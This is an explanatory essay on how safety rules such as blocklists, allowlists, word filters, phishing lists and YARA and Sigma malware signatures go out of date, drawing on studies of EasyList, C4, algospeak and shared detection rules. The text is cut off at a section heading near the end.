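# Writing safety rules that stay valid as vocabularies, standards and tools change

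## What a safety rule refers to, and how it goes out of date

A safety rule separates what is allowed from what is not. Website moderators keep lists of forbidden words, browsers check addresses against lists of known fraudulent sites, and companies that let an artificial intelligence (AI) agent work on their computers decide in advance which commands it may run. Each rule has to describe the things it covers, and it can go out of date when those things change but the description doesn't. People coin words, criminals register new web addresses, and programmers add commands and file formats.

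How quickly that happens depends largely on how the rule picks out what it covers. Airport security relies on three methods at once. In *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports*, the British government bars corkscrews from the cabin and admits spoons. This is an enumerated rule, one that names the items it covers one by one. The government also bars any scissors with blades longer than 6 cm. That is a structural rule: it covers items by a property they have, such as their form, their origin or the resource they touch, whatever anyone calls them. And in its general guidance, *Hand luggage restrictions*, it warns that security staff will stop anything they consider dangerous, even an item they would normally allow. That is a purpose rule, which states the harm to be prevented and leaves each case to a judge, human or model. (Lawyers call it a "standard" and have long argued over when it serves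 better than a precise rule. The word also means a published technical specification, so "purpose rule" avoids a muddle.)

Working rules mix the three. The government's list of restricted liquids includes drinks, soup, jam, mascara and toothpaste, and ends with "any other solutions and items of similar consistency", so it also covers future cosmetics of that kind. The Civil Aviation Authority's *What items can I travel with* adds a purpose rule to its list of prohibited articles, since airports may confiscate anything they consider dangerous, whether or not it is listed. This creates uncertainty, so the authority has to advise passengers with doubts to ask the airport and the airline before they travel.

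### Blocklists, allowlists and the default

An enumerated rule is either a blocklist, which forbids the items it names and allows everything else, or an allowlist, which allows only the items it names. (The older terms are blacklist and whitelist.) The two differ in their default, which is what happens to an item the rule does not name.

CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a guide for programmers, gives an example with six options, A to F, of which only A, B and C are safe. One programmer writes a blocklist of D, E and F, and another writes an allowlist of A, B and C. The two lists give the same answer for all six options. Then a dangerous new option, Z, appears. The blocklist lets Z through until somebody notices and adds it, while the allowlist stops it immediately, even though the programmer who wrote the list had never heard of Z.

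If Z is harmless, however, the blocklist correctly allows it and the allowlist wrongly blocks it. The default therefore determines which kind of mistake the rule will make in future cases. CodePath recommends the allowlist, and with it the security principle of denying by default, wherever a programmer can list the legitimate values, but often nobody can. IEEE's *Blacklisting* points out that an email provider can't list every legitimate sender in the world, though it can list confirmed sources of spam.

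Structural rules also have a default for items they don't cover, but fewer new items fall under it. A limit on blade length keeps scissors with a 7 cm blade out of the cabin whatever their brand, but it doesn't cover objects that are dangerous for other reasons. A purpose rule can in principle be applied to any new item, but whoever applies it may judge the item wrongly.

### How a rule ages

The most obvious failure is a miss, a harmful item that the rule lets through, like Z on the blocklist. The opposite failure is a false block, a harmless item that the rule stops. Any imperfect rule produces some of both from the start, and more as time passes. Corrections can be slow. EasyList, the most popular list for blocking web advertisements, depends on volunteers, and *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that five people had made about 77% of the changes to it.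 According to *Agentic AI* (2026), false blocks on the list could last for weeks or months under such a centralised arrangement.

A third failure is the dead entry, a listed item that is no longer in use. Snyder and colleagues applied EasyList to pages from 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018, and 90.16% of the rules they tested never matched anything. *SoK* (2025) cites that figure as a sign of stale entries, but the share of dead rules is probably a good deal smaller. Of the 2,202 rules added during the 74 days, which had little time to go out of date, only 208 (9.45%) matched anything. Most of the unmatched rules therefore look narrow, written for sites or pages outside the sample. Some are surely stale, since over nine years contributors added 124,615 rules and removed only 52,146, and half of the removed rules had stayed for more than 3.8 years.

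A single dead entry does no harm, but many of them take up room. Apple's phones accepted at most 50,000 blocking rules when Snyder and colleagues tested them, and EasyList alone used about 40,000. That left little space for the regional lists that people browsing in other languages depend on.

In the fourth failure, an item keeps its name while its meaning or powers change. This failure is the hardest to notice because the entry still matches. IP addresses are one example. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) reports that more than 60% of machines kept a single address during a two-month study, but some of the others changed addresses with a median period of 24 hours. If an administrator blocks the address of one of those machines, by the next day the entry may wrongly block a stranger and miss the original offender, who now connects from another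 address.

Permissions go stale in the same way. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) studied systems that accept control of a web domain as proof of identity. Domains expire and change hands, so they counted the links that remained after the domain ownership behind them had ended. The share was about 3% for new domains in the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. It was 15% for the publishing names on Maven Central, a public store of Java software, and 24% for the links that ENS, a naming system for cryptocurrency wallets, records on its blockchain.

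The timing of the check explains most of the spread. Maven Central and the blockchain version of ENS verify ownership once and never again. Certificates expire, and a newer version of ENS, which verifies ownership at every use, had no stale links. For 214 of the stale Maven names, somebody published software under the name after its domain had passed to a new registrant. That makes an attack possible but does not prove that one took place. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also cite an actual attack, in which the buyer of a company that made a widely used WordPress plug-in released new versions with a backdoor, and an allowlist that included the plug-in would have kept admitting it.

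### Drift and reaction

Some of this change is drift, which would have happened without any rule, and some is reaction, which happens because of the rule. Vocabulary drifts even without moderation. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026) follows earlier work by the same researchers on a historical corpus made up mostly of books and other publications. In that corpus, they found that new words appear mainly to name new concepts in areas of growing cultural importance, and to a lesser extent to fill gaps between existing meanings.

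In machine learning, "concept drift" means a change over time in the data a trained model relies on. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts such changes by their cause. One of its categories, target drift, can lower a model's accuracy while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Similarly, an item listed in a safety rule can change while its name stays the same, and a maintainer who watches only for unfamiliar items will miss the change.

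*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives three signs that a change is a reaction to a rule: only the malicious items change, the change depends on the particular classifier in service, and it aims to defeat that classifier. Reaction should therefore show up most around widely used rules. In *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019) could check this because they followed both a popular ad-blocking list, EasyList, and a little-used one, Nano Defender, which targets code that detects ad blockers. In 2017 they visited the 5,000 most popular websites daily for 120 days and recorded which rules still matched. EasyList lost 0.13% of its effectiveness per day, or about 10% in 75 days, and then seemed to level off. Nano Defender showed no decay.

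The obscure list serves as a rough control, because both lists should have decayed if ordinary website redesign were the cause. Drazner and colleagues concede that drift might affect EasyList more than a more narrowly targeted list, and they have little data on Nano Defender after about 45 days. A year later, Snyder and colleagues detected more than 2,000 cases in which an advertisement's address changed so that an EasyList rule no longer matched it, but they found no statistically significant reaction among advertisers in general. The two findings are compatible if only a minority of advertisers respond.

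### The arithmetic of update lag

Update lag is the time between the appearance of a new item and its entry in the rule. Its effect depends on how long items live. Suppose the users of a forum coin ten harmful terms a week and use each one for eight weeks, and the moderators list each term three weeks after it appears. At any moment 10 × 8 = 80 terms are in use. The ones younger than three weeks, 10 × 3 = 30 of them, are not yet on the list. That leaves 30 of 80 unlisted, or 37.5%. In general:

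unlisted share = (arrivals × lag) ÷ (arrivals × lifetime) = lag ÷ lifetime

This holds as long as the lag is shorter than the lifetime. If the lag is longer, the unlisted share is 100%, because every term has fallen out of use by the time it is listed. The number of new terms cancels out, so twice as many would double the moderators' work but leave the share unchanged, provided they still listed each term within three weeks.

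If users watch the list and drop each term one week after the moderators add it, a term's life shrinks to four weeks. Forty terms are then in use and the same 30 are unlisted, so the unlisted share is 75%. If people write as many harmful posts as before, the misses double even though the moderators work as fast as they did. Faster listing also helps less. When users don't react to the list, cutting the lag to a week and a half halves the unlisted share, from 37.5% to 18.75%. When they do, the same cut also shortens each term's life to two and a half weeks, so the share falls only from 75% to 60%.

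The same calculation applies to an allowlist, where lag divided by lifetime gives the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Allowlists don't provoke the reaction that blocklists do, because people don't abandon a useful tool when an administrator approves it.

The formula assumes that new items arrive at a steady rate, that all items have the same lag and lifetime, that every harmful item is eventually listed, and that all items are used equally often. None of these assumptions holds exactly. For example, a burst of coinages after a public event leaves all the new terms unlisted for three weeks, regardless of the long-run share of unlisted terms. Phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to collect passwords, is the best test of the other assumptions, because researchers have measured both how long the sites last and how long the lists take to add them.

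The central idea holds up well under that test. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate et al., 2024) followed 42,358 web domains that disappeared within a day of registration, more than half of them within six hours. Ten blocklists together flagged 2,123 of these domains, 94% of them only after they had disappeared. When the same blocklists flagged newly registered domains that lasted longer before removal, only 5% were flagged after they had been removed.

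A single figure for the lag is harder to defend. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a malicious domain and its listing, and a mean of 206.4 days. The median for each impersonated brand ranged from 1.3 days for the Russian retailer Ozon to 440.4 days for Microsoft. These figures overstate the exposure because they are measured from registration, which may come well before the first fraud. When lags and lifetimes vary this much, dividing the average lag by the average lifetime can mislead badly. The correct numerator is the average time that items spend in use and unlisted.

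In *7 Days Later*, for example, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that phishing sites in their sample stayed up for an average of 54 hours after the first report, with a median of only 5.46 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into several major browsers, took 4.5 days on average to list a site. About 16% of sites outlasted that delay and stayed up for another 7.2 days on average, so the list could still block some live sites, even though the first two averages alone would suggest that it never does.

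Google also listed only 18.4% of the sites at all, which contradicts the assumption that every item is eventually listed. If the forum's moderators never found half of the 80 terms, those 40 would stay off the list for good and another 15 would still be waiting to be added, leaving 69% unlisted.

The assumption of equal use fails in two ways. The first is that victims come early in an attack. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured visits to phishing pages that imitated one financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last and was detected after nine, so the formula predicts that 43% of the traffic precedes detection, but about 62% did. Browser warnings peaked another seven hours later, so the time to detection understates the delay before protection. Front-loaded attacks are hardly peculiar to one company, although Lee and colleagues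 object that a sample from one brand may not represent phishing in general.

Some items are also used far more than others. The largest tenth of the attacks that Oest and colleagues recorded accounted for 89.13% of the victims, so a list that misses few sites can still miss most of the harm, and one that misses many sites can still cover most of it. Coded language is similarly uneven. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) records 184 distinct coded expressions in Chinese online reviews, of which 111 appear exactly once, while a small number recur. A moderator who put all 111 on a blocklist would mostly be adding entries that never match anything again. A shorter lag in updating the list helps with the few expressions that spread.

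## Blocklists of words in content moderation

A word filter checks text against a blocklist of words. Social networks, games and forums use word filters on what people post, and developers of language models use them to clean web pages for training. Most of a filter's errors occur because it compares strings of characters, while the people who maintain the list care about meaning.

### How a word filter works

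Suppose the moderators of a trade-union forum want to stop members from calling each other "scab", an insult for someone who works during a strike, so they put the word on a blocklist. The moderation program first splits each message into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks. It then normalises the words, converting variant spellings into one form, for example by changing capitals to small letters and removing accents. Next it looks for each word in the list. If it finds a match, it may delete the message, mask the word, warn the writer or refer the message to a moderator.

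Splitting text into words is hardest in languages such as Chinese, which has no spaces between words. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two harmless phrases, "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD", that together form the name of an online gambling brand. A filter that splits the name into its parts misses it. If moderators list the whole name as a single string, the filter may also block a student's question about doctoral study in the Philippines. Emoji can also be lost at this step if the program treats them as punctuation and discards them. If the program keeps them, moderators can list them, but most emoji that people use as code also have an innocent use.

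Normalisation decides whether the filter catches a respelling. It misses any variant that the programmers haven't provided for, and each conversion they add can merge words that ought to stay separate. Once the program has changed capitals to small letters, it can't tell a man named Dick from an obscenity. If it also shortens repeated letters, to catch drawn-out spellings, the listed word "ass" becomes "as", and the filter will stop a large share of all English messages unless somebody writes an exception. (Look-alike letters from other alphabets are a separate problem, which calls for rules about permitted characters.)

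New slang causes a miss at the third step because the list doesn't contain it. The matching method can also cause errors. If the program looks for "scab" anywhere in the text, it also blocks "scabbard" and "scabies". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. If the program matches only whole words, it avoids those false blocks but misses "scabs" unless the moderators list the plural. The pipeline for preparing training text in *FLUX* (2026) applies both methods to web page addresses. It matches words on one list only if they stand alone between hyphens or full stops, and strings on the other wherever they occur. This is sensible if the second list contains only strings that rarely appear inside innocent words.

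When a word's meaning changes, the filter still matches it and acts on it as before, rightly or wrongly. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful vocabulary in historical and modern texts, records seven neutral senses of "scab" and two derogatory ones. A filter that blocks the word would therefore also block a union member's question about how to treat a healing wound. *HALTT* itself counts words without regard to sense, and warns that such counts can include people named Karen.

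### What the C4 word list removed

The harm from a false block depends on the last step, the action taken when a word matches. The public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" began as a way to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocompletion, where a user loses one suggestion to a false block. Google researchers later used the same list to build C4, a collection of English web pages for training language models, and deleted every page that contained a listed word even once.

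Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this filter. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (roughly, words), or 21%. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. If innocent text contains a listed word once in every 10,000 words on average, the probability that a page of n words contains at least one is:

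1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

That comes to about 4% for a page of 430 words and 13% for a page of 1,400. Long pornographic pages would pull the averages in the same direction, so the totals alone don't show how many deletions were mistakes.

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the pages the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Many of the remaining 69% of pages must have been ordinary medical or legal writing, but some may have been blocked correctly, because C4's builders also wanted to remove hateful and toxic text, which can occur in a page on any subject.

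The deletions also affected some groups more than others. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted pages with the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages in this small sample did contain the kind of material that C4's builders wanted to remove.

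Dodge and colleagues' most quoted result concerns dialect. They used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in, and found that the filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks because the model assigned so few pages to African American English. The published shares imply that the filter deleted roughly 185,000 of them. The model was trained on tweets, and if it misclassified slang on 0.6% of the 30 million deleted pages as African American English, that error alone would account for all 185,000.

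There are still good reasons to expect a real difference. Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them and now use those words among themselves. The list includes one such word. People find it less offensive when a Black speaker says it, but a word filter has no information about who is speaking.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to clean web text. Later developers kept blocklists but applied them to web addresses instead of page text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million web domains and then scores the words in each page's address, giving more weight to the worse ones. An address contains perhaps ten words, so an innocent match is far less likely there than on a full page, and with weighted scores, one mild word need not exclude a page. However, this step misses harmful pages with unremarkable addresses.

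### How people respond to word filters

People on social networks notice when words are blocked and change how they write, whereas the people who wrote the pages missing from C4 probably never heard of the filter. In an early example, Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and attached warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the blocked tags, and that the communities that did so grew stronger.

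The university's 2016 press release was titled *Banning words on Instagram doesn't help—it makes it worse*. The claim that bans make things worse is hard to establish from posts alone, because the most committed users are probably also the readiest to learn a new tag, and nobody knows what they would have done without the ban. The researchers proposed that Instagram's search box suggest terms related to recovery instead of similar tags.

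*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that users had begun to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that when platforms ban variants of blocked words, users either invent more or adopt ordinary words, which a platform can't block without also blocking innocent posts. Some of the communication has moved into images and sound, which word filters can't check.

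Much of this coded language, called "algospeak" (from "algorithm" and "speak"), comes from people who break no rule. In interviews in June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators explained why they used it. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, gay and lesbian life, and race. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video as harassment or bullying because it contained the word "harassment", but had left up videos in which the word was partly masked. Another said TikTok usually left racist abuse up but removed videos criticising it. The creators had learned by trial and error which words to avoid.

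The interviewers had found these creators by searching TikTok for 70 known coded terms, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The creators also couldn't see why TikTok had removed a video. TikTok uses machine learning and human moderators as well as any word list it may have, and a researcher told the University of Illinois that no public statistics on its moderation exist. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, notes that people avoid some words "just in case", assuming that a platform has listed them.

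Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured the extent of such assumptions in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they have much larger audiences. Using a language model and checking every entry by hand, Zhao compiled a dictionary of 2,067 terms that creators had respelled in their captions. The dictionary covers only one kind of respelling, so the counts are a lower bound.

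About 80% of the channels altered some words, but creators came nowhere near altering words consistently on any topic. Across all topics, they altered roughly 90,000 of 3.3 million uses of the words in the dictionary, or 2.7%. They altered words for killing most often. They were also wary of harmless-looking words like "first" and "most", apparently because China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", even though the videos are film summaries and not advertisements.

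Some of the videos do contain advertisements, which the creators read out themselves in the middle of the story. Zhao expected creators to be more careful in these videos, since they had more to lose. In fact the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower, after allowing for the length of the captions and the popularity of the channel. For the 189 most frequently altered terms it was 3.11 points lower. The average conceals opposite movements, as these shares of altered uses show:

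| Topic | All videos | Videos without an advertisement, same channels and days | Videos with an advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.51% | 6.55% | 3.61% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.25% | 5.41% | 2.56% |
| Weapons | 3.47% | 5.78% | 2.45% |
| Police | 3.18% | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| Blood | 2.44% | 2.91% | 3.40% |
| "First", "most" and similar | 1.79% | 2.21% | 3.02% |

Creators were more careful with superlatives in the videos where the law does apply. Zhao admits that it is unclear why they were less careful about weapons and police. Only 498 videos had an advertisement, so the differences between topics may not be reliable.

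It is also unclear whether most of these words were ever on a list. Zhao ran a sample of the captions, with the plain words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check their texts before posting. Together, the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and most of their several thousand flags fell on words that creators had left alone. A Douyin vice-president has said that the language restrictions apply only to e-commerce, and has called it a rumour that users must write "mi" (rice) for money. Zhao couldn't inspect Douyin's filter to test this. But the creators didn't trust the company's assurances, and Zhao concludes that their beliefs about moderation shape their language more than the moderation itself does.

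People may avoid a word long after a platform has removed it from its blocklist, or even if it was never listed. This also makes the coded terms they use instead poor candidates for a blocklist, because film reviewers and sex educators use many of them. A moderator who lists such a term will block these people along with anyone who uses it to do harm.

### How fast coded terms turn over

The faster coded terms change, the harder it is for moderators to catch up with them. The best recent measurement of this change comes from Zhang and colleagues, who extracted frequent Chinese terms from a public web archive every February from 2021 to 2026 and sorted them into categories. For each category, they calculated the overlap between years, which is the number of terms found in both years divided by the number found in either. If two years have 100 terms each and share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150,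 or 33%. The vocabulary of pornography and online gambling overlapped less from one year to the next than ordinary vocabulary did, and very little of it lasted the full five years.

Some of this turnover is an artefact of sampling. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a 0.25% sample of a collection, it recovered 77% of the terms that a full count would have found. They used a larger sample, 1%, for the yearly comparison, but two samples would differ somewhat even if the web had not changed. Sampling affects every category, so the contrast between gambling and ordinary language is probably not due to it. The cause is less certain, because although Zhang and colleagues suggest that sites change their wording after authorities ban them, gambling businesses also open, close and rename themselves for other reasons.

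Terms vary from place to place as well as from year to year. Zhang and colleagues looked for pornographic, gambling and other unwanted terms in 11 Chinese text collections and found 106,671, of which 96.4% occurred in only one collection and just 252 in eight or more. Similarly, most of the coded expressions recorded in Chinese restaurant and shop reviews appeared exactly once. Established slurs last far longer, and *HALTT* found the ones it checked in use in both its older and its modern texts.

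A short list of long-lived terms would need little upkeep, but the terms that last are often the wrong ones to block. In the gambling category, Zhang and colleagues give "casino" as an example of a persistent term and the name of a particular betting platform as an example of a short-lived one. The platform's name is much safer to block, since few people would use it innocently, but it soon falls out of use. "Casino" will go on matching for years, in news reports and hotel reviews as well as in gambling advertisements.

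Zhao found no consistent change over time in how often creators altered words on the main topics. However, most of the channels were new, and the rate could stay steady even if creators were quickly replacing old altered forms with new ones.

### The case for keeping word lists

A computer can check a word against a list of millions in a tiny fraction of a second, so the RefinedWeb pipeline checked web addresses before any step that needed much computing power. Lists can also take little work to maintain. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) relies on a list that schools use to restrict internet access. It has about 3.7 million entries for adult sites, and one man, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week with contributions from volunteers and automatic programs.

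However, that example makes word lists look better than they are, because its entries are web addresses. An address identifies one site at a time, but different groups can use the same word differently, and somebody has to know how they use it. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that lexicons may work badly for communities missing from the data used to compile them. The low price also doesn't account for the harm false blocks do to other people.

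Developers of training data can sometimes openly accept the loss of harmless text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking whole sites on which forbidden expressions were too frequent. The developers knew that this would exclude many harmless sites, but preferred that to letting harmful text through. They could accept the loss because 173 million pages remained. But a large total doesn't make up for losses concentrated in one dialect or subject, and on a social network every false block stops a particular person from speaking.

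A stronger argument for blocklists is that they are predictable, because the same word produces the same result every time. A language model's verdict may vary, and models can misread new slang, a weakness that *Hatevolution* (2025) examined in 20 of them. But users can predict what a filter will block only if they know what is on the list. Publishing the list also informs people who want to evade it, while keeping it secret leaves everybody guessing, as the Chinese film reviewers were. Publication does the least harm when the entries are already obvious, such as well-known slurs.

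The last argument for word lists is that users can appeal the blocks they cause. A moderator can tell a user exactly which word caused the block and correct the entry if it was a mistake. The C4 audit supports this argument, since Dodge and colleagues could reconstruct what the filter had removed only because the list was public. But an appeal doesn't help the user if the reviewer only confirms that the word occurs in the message. The reviewer must be allowed to decide that the message was harmless despite the word, and that requires a purpose rule.

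Even a perfectly maintained list covers only harm that depends on particular words. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can be hateful or lewd without using such words. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) found that the children's gaming platform's chat filter had masked text in 88,273 of about 2.04 million lines but often missed harm that emerged over several messages.

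Word lists therefore suit uses where the entries have few innocent meanings, the texts are short and the action is mild, as in autocompletion. They are poorly suited to uses where a single match deletes a long page or suspends an account. Moderators can avoid that risk and keep the speed of a list by using it to choose which messages a person reads first.

### Whether better normalisation solves the problem

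A respelling is useful only if readers can recognise the original word, and a program can often learn to do the same. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) reports an experiment that tested seven language models on 700 examples of disguised COVID-19 misinformation, with five degrees of disguise. Heavier disguise made the models less likely to detect a term, but also less likely to understand it. Better normalisation should therefore push people towards disguises that fewer readers can follow.

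The experiment used language models in place of human readers, which probably exaggerates how much a heavy disguise hinders understanding. Members of a community see the same code every day and can learn it by heart, so even an obscure term becomes easy for them to read. The disguise shuts out outsiders and newcomers. This is a real loss for a harmful community because it becomes harder to find, but its existing members can carry on.

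Normalisation can also make a list much shorter. Zhang and colleagues grouped 630,684 Chinese web terms, both harmless and harmful, into 92,972 families, an average of nearly seven terms each. Each family is built around the shortest string that its members share. Where a whole family is harmful, one entry for that string can replace separate entries for its members and catch future variants. But some families mix harmless and harmful terms, and an entry for the shared string would block both.

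Normalisation doesn't help when people coin a new word or give an old one a second meaning, because there is no listed spelling to restore. The TikTok creators found that the platform soon began to recognise respellings but that completely new words lasted longer, so they turned to new words, and some of them to gestures and pictures. The eating-disorder communities on Instagram had made a similar shift years earlier.

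Better normalisation catches careless or casual respelling, which may be a large part of what a filter has to handle. It mostly just delays determined users, and may leave moderators with a harder problem if those users switch to ordinary words. Moderators can add a respelled slur to the list with little risk to other users, but they must either allow an ordinary word or block everyone who uses it in its usual sense.

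## Malware signatures and the exceptions that pile up in them

A malware signature is a blocklist entry that stores a pattern identifying a known malicious file or behaviour. Authors of signatures have more choice than a moderator writing a blocklist of words, because a signature can name a particular file, the server the file contacts, a piece of text inside it, or something the program does once it is running. How long a signature stays useful depends partly on which of these its author chose.

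Many signatures only raise an alert, and an analyst decides whether it matters. A mistaken match then causes a false alarm instead of a false block. False alarms take up the analyst's time, and enough of them make the analyst less attentive.

### From hashes to behaviour

The narrowest signature is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte produces a different one. A harmless file will practically never match a listed hash by accident. But *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), an internet technical guide from the RFC Editor, ranks hashes as both the most precise signatures and the most fragile. An attacker only has to rebuild the program from its source code to give it a new hash.

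The guide places IP addresses above hashes, and domain names above IP addresses. Analysts know the full ranking as the Pyramid of Pain, because signatures near the top cause more trouble for an attacker who wants to get round them:

| What the signature names | What the attacker has to change | Usual source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A file's hash | One byte of the file | Almost none |
| An IP address | The server | Somebody else takes over the address |
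| A domain name | The registered name | A new owner, or an honest site that attackers broke into |
| Text or code inside a file | That part of the program | Harmless files with the same text |
| A tool | The tool itself | Administrators who use the tool for honest work |
| A behaviour | The method of attack | Harmless programs that do the same thing |

The entries near the bottom of the pyramid, which come first in the table, make up ordinary blocklists. Those near the top are structural rules because they cover any program with a certain property, including programs that nobody has written yet. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* divides signatures into five levels on the same principle. The lowest level, "ephemeral values", includes hashes, and the highest covers features that an attack technique can't do without. For example, ransomware locks a victim's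 files and demands money for them, so it has to alter those files no matter how its author writes it.

Backup and encryption programs alter a lot of files too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense accepts that precision is harder to achieve towards the top, and its latest version adds a method for judging from the context whether an ambiguous action is malicious. (Detectors that learn such properties from examples face the same difficulty.)

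The ranking describes how attackers could respond to a signature and how hard that would be for them, but not how many of them respond.

### A YARA rule and a Sigma rule

YARA is a language for describing patterns in files. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) illustrates it with a joke rule against a "Time-Wasting Virus". The rule has three parts. The first gives a description, an author and a threat level, and has no effect on what the rule matches. The second lists three pieces of text: "I'll fix it later", "Just one more coffee" and part of the web address of YouTube's short videos. The third is the condition, "any of them", so a scanner reports a match if a file contains at least one of the three texts.

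An office chat log containing "Just one more coffee" would match that condition. If the analyst required all three texts instead, the chat log would not be flagged, but the rule would also miss any version of the virus in which one of the texts was different. Writers of real rules face the same choice, and they try to make it easier by picking text or machine code that harmless files are unlikely to contain.

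Sigma is a format for rules about log records, the entries a computer writes when, for example, a program starts or a user logs in. A security team translates a Sigma rule into the query language of its own log system, which then checks every record against it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, explain the format with a rule about certutil, a Windows program for managing digital certificates. Certutil can also convert a file into Base64, a way of writing any data in ordinary characters, and intruders can use this to disguise data they are stealing. The rule reads the records of newly started programs on Windows and applies three tests:

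1. The program's file name is certutil.exe.
2. The program's original file name, which its maker stored inside it, is CertUtil.exe.
3. The command contains "-encode".

The rule raises an alert if the record passes test 3 and at least one of the other two. It contains no malware names, so it applies to any intruder who uses certutil this way, with old or new malware. But it still depends on other names, so it would stop matching if Microsoft renamed the option. It also doesn't cover other programs that do the same conversion.

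Administrators also encode files for good reasons, and the rule includes a note about false alarms. A team that gets too many false alarms can add an exception, a clause that stops the rule from applying in a named circumstance. In Sigma, the maintainer does this in a few lines by describing the harmless case in a separate block and changing the condition from "selection" to "selection and not filter".

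### Shared YARA rules and their age

Analysts share YARA rules freely, mostly by copying them. In July 2025, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public code repositories on GitHub. They grouped rules whose text was at least 65% similar, which left about 94,400 distinct rules with an average of 89 copies each. The exact number depends on the grouping method, which made a fair number of mistakes on a deliberately difficult test, but most of the collection is clearly copies.

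The median repository had gone 782 days without an update. Copied rules don't update with the originals, so when a rule's author corrects a fault, the old version stays in every repository that copied it earlier.

The study also reports a median copying delay of 1,525 days, or 4.2 years, counted from the date each distinct rule first appeared anywhere to the date another repository included it. This delay can't show that rules are outdated, although the researchers conclude that much of the shared stock is. Suppose an analyst publishes a rule in 2014 and somebody copies it into a new collection in 2024. The copying delay is ten years, even though anyone could have downloaded the rule since 2014 and it may work as well as it ever did. Collectors who gather old rules more thoroughly have longer delays. The security company ReversingLabs has a delay of zero, as one would expect of a company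 that publishes its own rules.

To measure loss of detection, one would have to run the same rules against malware from successive years, which Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues did not do. They ran the 14,595 rules that occurred in at least three repositories on 4,026 malicious files and 2,000 clean ones. Some of these rules matched many clean files, even though an automatic checker had given the rules an average of 99.45 out of 100 for the way they were written.

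One rule, which looks for Base64 text, raised 1,337 false alarms. Its pattern matches any unbroken run of at least twelve letters or digits, including the word "international". The rule's name suggests that its author meant it to label a file's contents, not to flag the file as malware. It becomes a malware signature only when somebody loads a whole collection of rules into a scanner without reading them. By contrast, a rule called SierraBravo_Two, which looks for distinctive machine code in a particular part of a program file, raised no false alarms.

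The researchers left out rules that matched nothing, since these may target malware that was missing from the sample, and they don't present the results as absolute measures of performance. The results also provide little evidence about how rules age, since the Base64 rule would have been just as noisy when its author wrote it.

The study has better evidence on update lag, which it measured for 14 malware families as the time from public disclosure to the first public YARA rule. WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak reported around the world, had a rule the same day, and Sunburst, a well-publicised backdoor, had one within two days. The first rule took 1,236 days for Emotet and 4,589 days, more than twelve years, for QakBot, a program first used to steal bank details and later to deliver other malware.

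The study covers only public repositories, so users of commercial antivirus software may not have waited that long. It also identified the first rule by the family's name in a file name or a programmer's note, so it would miss a general rule that happened to catch QakBot. Even so, volunteers evidently write rules fastest for widely discussed attacks, and malware that attracts little attention can spread for a very long time before a public rule for it appears.

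### Old signatures that still catch intruders

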